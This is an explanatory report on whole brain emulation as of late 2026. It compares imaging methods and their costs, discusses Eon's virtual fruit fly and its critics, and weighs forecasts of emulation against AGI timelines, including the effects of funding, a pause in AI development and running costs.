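Nobody has combined ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. ExA-SPIM resolves about 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth in tissue expanded fourfold. With LICONN's 16-fold expansion, the same optics would resolve roughly 60 by 190 nanometres, while LICONN achieves about 20 by 50. To match LICONN, engineers would have to make the image three to four times sharper without losing speed. A lens in development should bring ExA-SPIM closer, to about 50 nanometres sideways at the highest planned expansion.

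The $4 billion pays for a one-year scan, and Dalrymple's $120 billion for a ten-year scan. In the table, every method has a ten-year schedule, which assumes the instruments last that long.

| Method | Scope-years or beamline-years | Instruments needed | Cost of instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet, Dalrymple's 2023 sum | 6 million | 600,000 | $120 billion |
| Electron microscopy, Collins's figure from the 2023 dialogue | 600,000 | 60,000 | $60 billion |
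| X-ray, Dalrymple's 2023 sum | 3,000 | 300 | $3 billion |
| LICONN as demonstrated, at $200,000 a microscope | 900,000 | 90,000 | $18 billion |
| LICONN tissue with ExA-SPIM speed, not demonstrated | 16,000 | 1,600 | $0.4 billion |

Protein barcoding would push the light-microscope figures back up. At the memo's four to six proteins per imaging pass, 20 proteins would take four or five passes. If every pass covered the whole brain, the one-year scan would cost up to $20 billion rather than $4 billion.

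### Costs beyond the microscopes

Before imaging, technicians or robots have to prepare the tissue. Under the memo's plan, they would treat about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing four to five days of chemical treatment and about an hour and a half of hands-on work. Preparing the blocks for a one-year scan would take 1,000 to 2,000 people.

Tracing the neurons could cost far more than imaging them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading means correcting the errors software makes when it traces neurons. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold and gets through about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. That could make a mouse connectome affordable, but a human brain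 would take about 18 billion hours at the same rate, so a human project needs proofreading to become almost fully automatic.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier with a different kind of barcode from Dalrymple's. It uses viruses to give each neuron its own combination of 18 added proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But only living neurons can make the proteins, so a human would have to receive the viruses before death.

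A crash program would also have to pay to learn how neurons change. The memo proposes growing neurons of known types, stimulating them, preserving them at a chosen moment and measuring their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheapest one-year scan. The memo's estimates are rough and were made with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. More money wouldn't remove all the delay, because each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. Simulating the molecules instead would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement with current algorithms, compared with $30 to $100 in the laboratory.

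Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that a team first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. He also estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which he gets by multiplying the cost for a mouse by 1,000. An emulation can't cost less than the connectome it requires. The estimates probably conflict because the connectome figure uses current prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation figure is for a project decades away. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would mean spending about one cent per neuron, but proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Schons says his estimates could easily be ten times too low.

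### What the first $100 million and $1 billion would buy

A summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) lists projects by price. About $100 million could fund an attempt to emulate an insect-sized brain, a first mouse connectome, or a full X-ray imaging centre. The insect project would do most to settle the dispute between Byrnes and Dalrymple. Schons would use the money to record and scan many insects or young fish, add molecular labels, and test which details improve a model. The results would show, before anyone pays to scan a larger brain, what data are needed to emulate it.

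About $1 billion could fund an attempt at a mouse emulation or connectomes of parts of a human brain. A whole human emulation appears only at budgets of $10 billion and above, as a project for a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies.

In 2023, Dalrymple was asked what he would start in his first week with $1 billion. He said he would set up teams to test both kinds of protein barcoding, build an X-ray beamline for brain imaging and grow organoids with many types of human neuron. Other teams would design robotic assembly lines for microscopes and train software to predict activity from scans. He also wanted to finish emulating *C. elegans*. His plan didn't include a human scan either.

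## Which is closer at the end of 2026?

Nobody has emulated any animal's whole brain, or even recorded all the activity in one. To set a model's parameters and check its predictions, researchers would like to record every electrical spike from every neuron while the animal behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment that had done this for more than 90% of the neurons in any species. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Most of these recordings use dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active, but these usually respond too slowly to show individual spikes.

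The worm has few neurons, but they are hard to record. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In freely moving worms, researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, or perhaps 5,000 if neighbouring fields count. In the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, LessWrong user djbinder describes BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. It reproduces a worm's basic movements but can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

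### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, cleaning its antennae and eating banana, with a display of its simulated brain alongside. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team joined Philip Shiu's model of the fly brain to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of the body. In each 15-millisecond step, the program turns whatever the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. Virtual dust, for example, excites touch neurons on the antennae, and their signals trigger grooming.

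The brain model sets a speed and a direction, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, controls the individual legs. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but it has little effect on behaviour so far. Learning, hunger and hormonal changes are largely missing.

Zeleznikow-Johnston points out in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) that the whole connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, so it can't show whether the brain model works correctly. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them.

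An experiment published two weeks after Eon's announcement supports this criticism. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton, Abe and colleagues used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. According to a reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the virtual fly moved convincingly after training. The team's training method differs from Eon's, so the experiment doesn't directly test Eon's fly, but it shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence for a correct brain model.

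Shiu's brain model had already done well in its own tests on feeding and grooming. Gizmodo's *Could this AI-simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* repeats a claim by Eon of 95% accuracy in matching real neurons' firing, but Eon's technical account reports no such test of the combined brain and body. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. (Shiu worked on the virtual fly and is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* discloses that he owns shares in Eon.)

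Better fly models may come fairly soon. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system and its links with the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. With it, modellers could replace some of Eon's hand-picked connections with real ones. For zebrafish, a team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same brain. Once the team finishes the wiring map, which Schons expected in 2026, other researchers can test how well wiring predicts activity in a single animal.

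### The mouse, and Stanford's human model

The largest brain by neuron count that anyone has fully mapped is that of the male fruit fly described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, more than 400 times as many, and no one has fully mapped its brain. The largest densely traced piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

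Researchers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but they guessed most of the wiring. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain. The model ran 120 times slower than a real brain.

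On 2 November 2026, Stanford University launched a project to build what news reports call a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants as of 11 November.

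Stanford's model won't be an emulation in the sense used here. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts brain activity and behaviour without a wiring map. One of the project's scanners locates activity to about a millimetre, and the other times it to about a millisecond. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, so the scans can't show what each one does. The team hopes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, plus behaviour, will recover finer detail than either scanner can record. If it does, the result would be closer to the "lo-fi" models discussed at the 2024 workshop. It also wouldn't be a digital twin as defined in IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), which uses the term for a copy of one brain that can still learn.

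### When might human emulation arrive?

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He bases it on technology trends and conversations with dozens of experts, and describes it as optimistic.

| Brain | Optimistic date | With his added error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | 2029–2034 | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | 2040s |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

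The later dates depend on success with a small brain first. Schons also thinks a proper emulation must include plasticity, but djbinder suspects the forecast still describes a model with fixed connections. djbinder says forecasts of human emulation usually refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds, and knows of none that predict this before the mid-2040s.

Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, or roughly 2031 to 2036. That is 11 to 18 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and even the 20-year limit, 2046, is slightly earlier. On these figures, emulation would come first only if AGI took more than two decades and Schons's optimistic case held. Djbinder's dates are one person's judgement, but shifting the probable range by a few years wouldn't change the order.

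Emulation is unlikely to catch up by itself because it has far fewer resources. The memo puts annual spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars and spending on AI in the hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much. It also cites a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will more than double during 2026, to the equivalent of 40 million H100s.

### Could AI speed up emulation?

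AI already traces neurons, and AGI could probably take over proofreading, experiment design and much of the programming. Schons doubts that these gains would multiply through the whole process, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling brain tissue, which chemicals take time to soak into however good the software is.

Djbinder estimates how long the remaining physical work would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

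| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and check at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. Djbinder's very optimistic total is about six months, which requires some steps to overlap and about $10 billion of equipment. Djbinder considers more than a year more realistic. The memo's summary gives "several years" and doesn't explain the difference.

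The first step is slow because the neurons need time to mature. The mouse is a safeguard, because a team that recorded the wrong proteins in a human brain couldn't go back for the right ones. Speeding up the human scan mostly requires buying more equipment. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 of the proposed microscopes, but manufacturers currently make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year.

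AI might shorten the first step by simulating molecules inside neurons instead of growing the neurons. Simulation is far more expensive today, but it shows every moment of a change, whereas a laboratory measurement destroys the neuron and captures only one moment. Better algorithms could also reduce the cost of simulation much more than the cost of growing cells. Djbinder still expects at least one round of real experiments to check the results.

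These estimates count from the arrival of AGI, but they assume a superintelligent AI that removes every obstacle except the physical ones. If AGI takes another year or two to become that capable, emulation will arrive later than estimated. AI can therefore bring emulation forward by decades and AGI will still come first, because emulation gets this help only after AGI exists.

### Could more money change the order?

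Djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would shorten the wait for it after AGI by about 0.3 months, or nine days. To get this figure, Djbinder estimates how much time all emulation research before AGI would save, then attributes a share of that time to the new $100 million.

| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation by then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to the extra $100 million | Time it saves |
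|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The third column matters most, and it is a guess. Djbinder assumes that AI would redo most earlier work faster and better, and that the hardest part, learning how neurons change (plasticity), can't get far without near-AGI tools. A mouse connectome finished before AGI might lack the molecular data an emulation needs. Someone who thinks early experiments could solve much of the plasticity problem would expect a larger benefit.

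djbinder estimates that spending $1 billion would bring emulation forward by only about half a month. The field is small and new laboratories take years to build and staff, so it couldn't use the money quickly, and djbinder expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. Spending on the scale of the AI industry could bring emulation forward substantially, but djbinder doesn't expect anyone to spend that much on it before AGI.

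### Could a pause in AI development give emulation time?

How long a pause in AI development would have to last for emulation to arrive depends on when the pause starts. If governments stopped AI just before djbinder's dates for AGI, emulation researchers would need 11 to 18 years to reach Schons's optimistic date, and possibly decades more. If the pause began after AGI, they might need only about a year. But they would need very capable AI to work that quickly, so the pause would have to stop further AI development while leaving existing systems available. Governments worried enough to stop AI might not allow that.

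Djbinder models a pause of the second kind by assuming a constant chance, h, that it collapses in any given month. If an emulation takes T months to build, the pause lasts long enough with probability e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months sooner raises that probability by approximately

hΔ × e^(−hT)

This gain is largest when the average pause lasts as long as the project (h = 1/T). For a 12-month project, the pause has a 37% chance of lasting long enough, and saving 0.3 months raises that chance by less than one percentage point. Raising it to 80% would require an average pause of about four and a half years.

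Djbinder then uses a rounder figure of 0.3 percentage points to estimate how much the $100 million would reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction). Djbinder also assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a pause if they were, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if emulations arrived before the pause ended. Multiplying all four numbers gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points. The last three are round guesses, so the result could easily be ten times too high or too low.

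### Could brain research speed up AI instead?

The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against trying to speed up emulation at all. A complete human emulation might make itself more intelligent and prevent an AI catastrophe, but a project is much more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of the problem. Partial knowledge of how the brain works could help companies build more capable AI, so on this view most projects would speed up AI without producing an emulation.

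One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping whole brains, citing Steven Byrnes's post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. A wiring map doesn't by itself reveal how a brain learns, so it is probably less useful to AI companies than a theory of learning. But Byrnes wants connectomes as a step towards understanding the brain, and he also fears that this understanding could lead to a new kind of AGI. The exception is justified only if the maps help safety research more than they help AI developers.

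Djbinder thinks the danger is small. In the memo's central estimate, neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by a little under a day, with a range of a few hours to four days. The 3% is based partly on past advances. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks but contributed little or nothing to transformers and most other recent methods.

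By this estimate, the same $100 million would bring emulation nine days closer and AGI one day closer. However, an average is a poor guide to the effect of a rare breakthrough. The memo discusses a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience provides a missing idea that speeds up AI by five years. A project devoted to the brain's learning rules would be more likely to find such an idea than a typical neuroscience project, so its share of spending probably understates the risk that it would speed up AI.

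### What would one emulation cost to run?

djbinder estimates that running a human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mainly to provide enough memory. With plasticity included, the state of all the synapses would take up about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill roughly 40,000 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The central estimate of 20,000 assumes that programmers can remove many of the weakest synapses without changing how the emulation behaves, which nobody has shown in a detailed brain model.

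These figures also depend on updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second. A simpler program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million chips.

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, which would cut the cost to $8,000 per hour of its thinking, compared with the memo's figure of $200 an hour for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A government might still pay for a few emulations if it needed particular people's judgement, but they would be far too expensive to use as a general workforce.

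Engineers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to copy the emulation. Djbinder thinks this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how memories and beliefs change over years. To learn those changes, the smaller network might need years of the emulation's life as training data. Even at five times human speed, each of those years would cost about $70 million.
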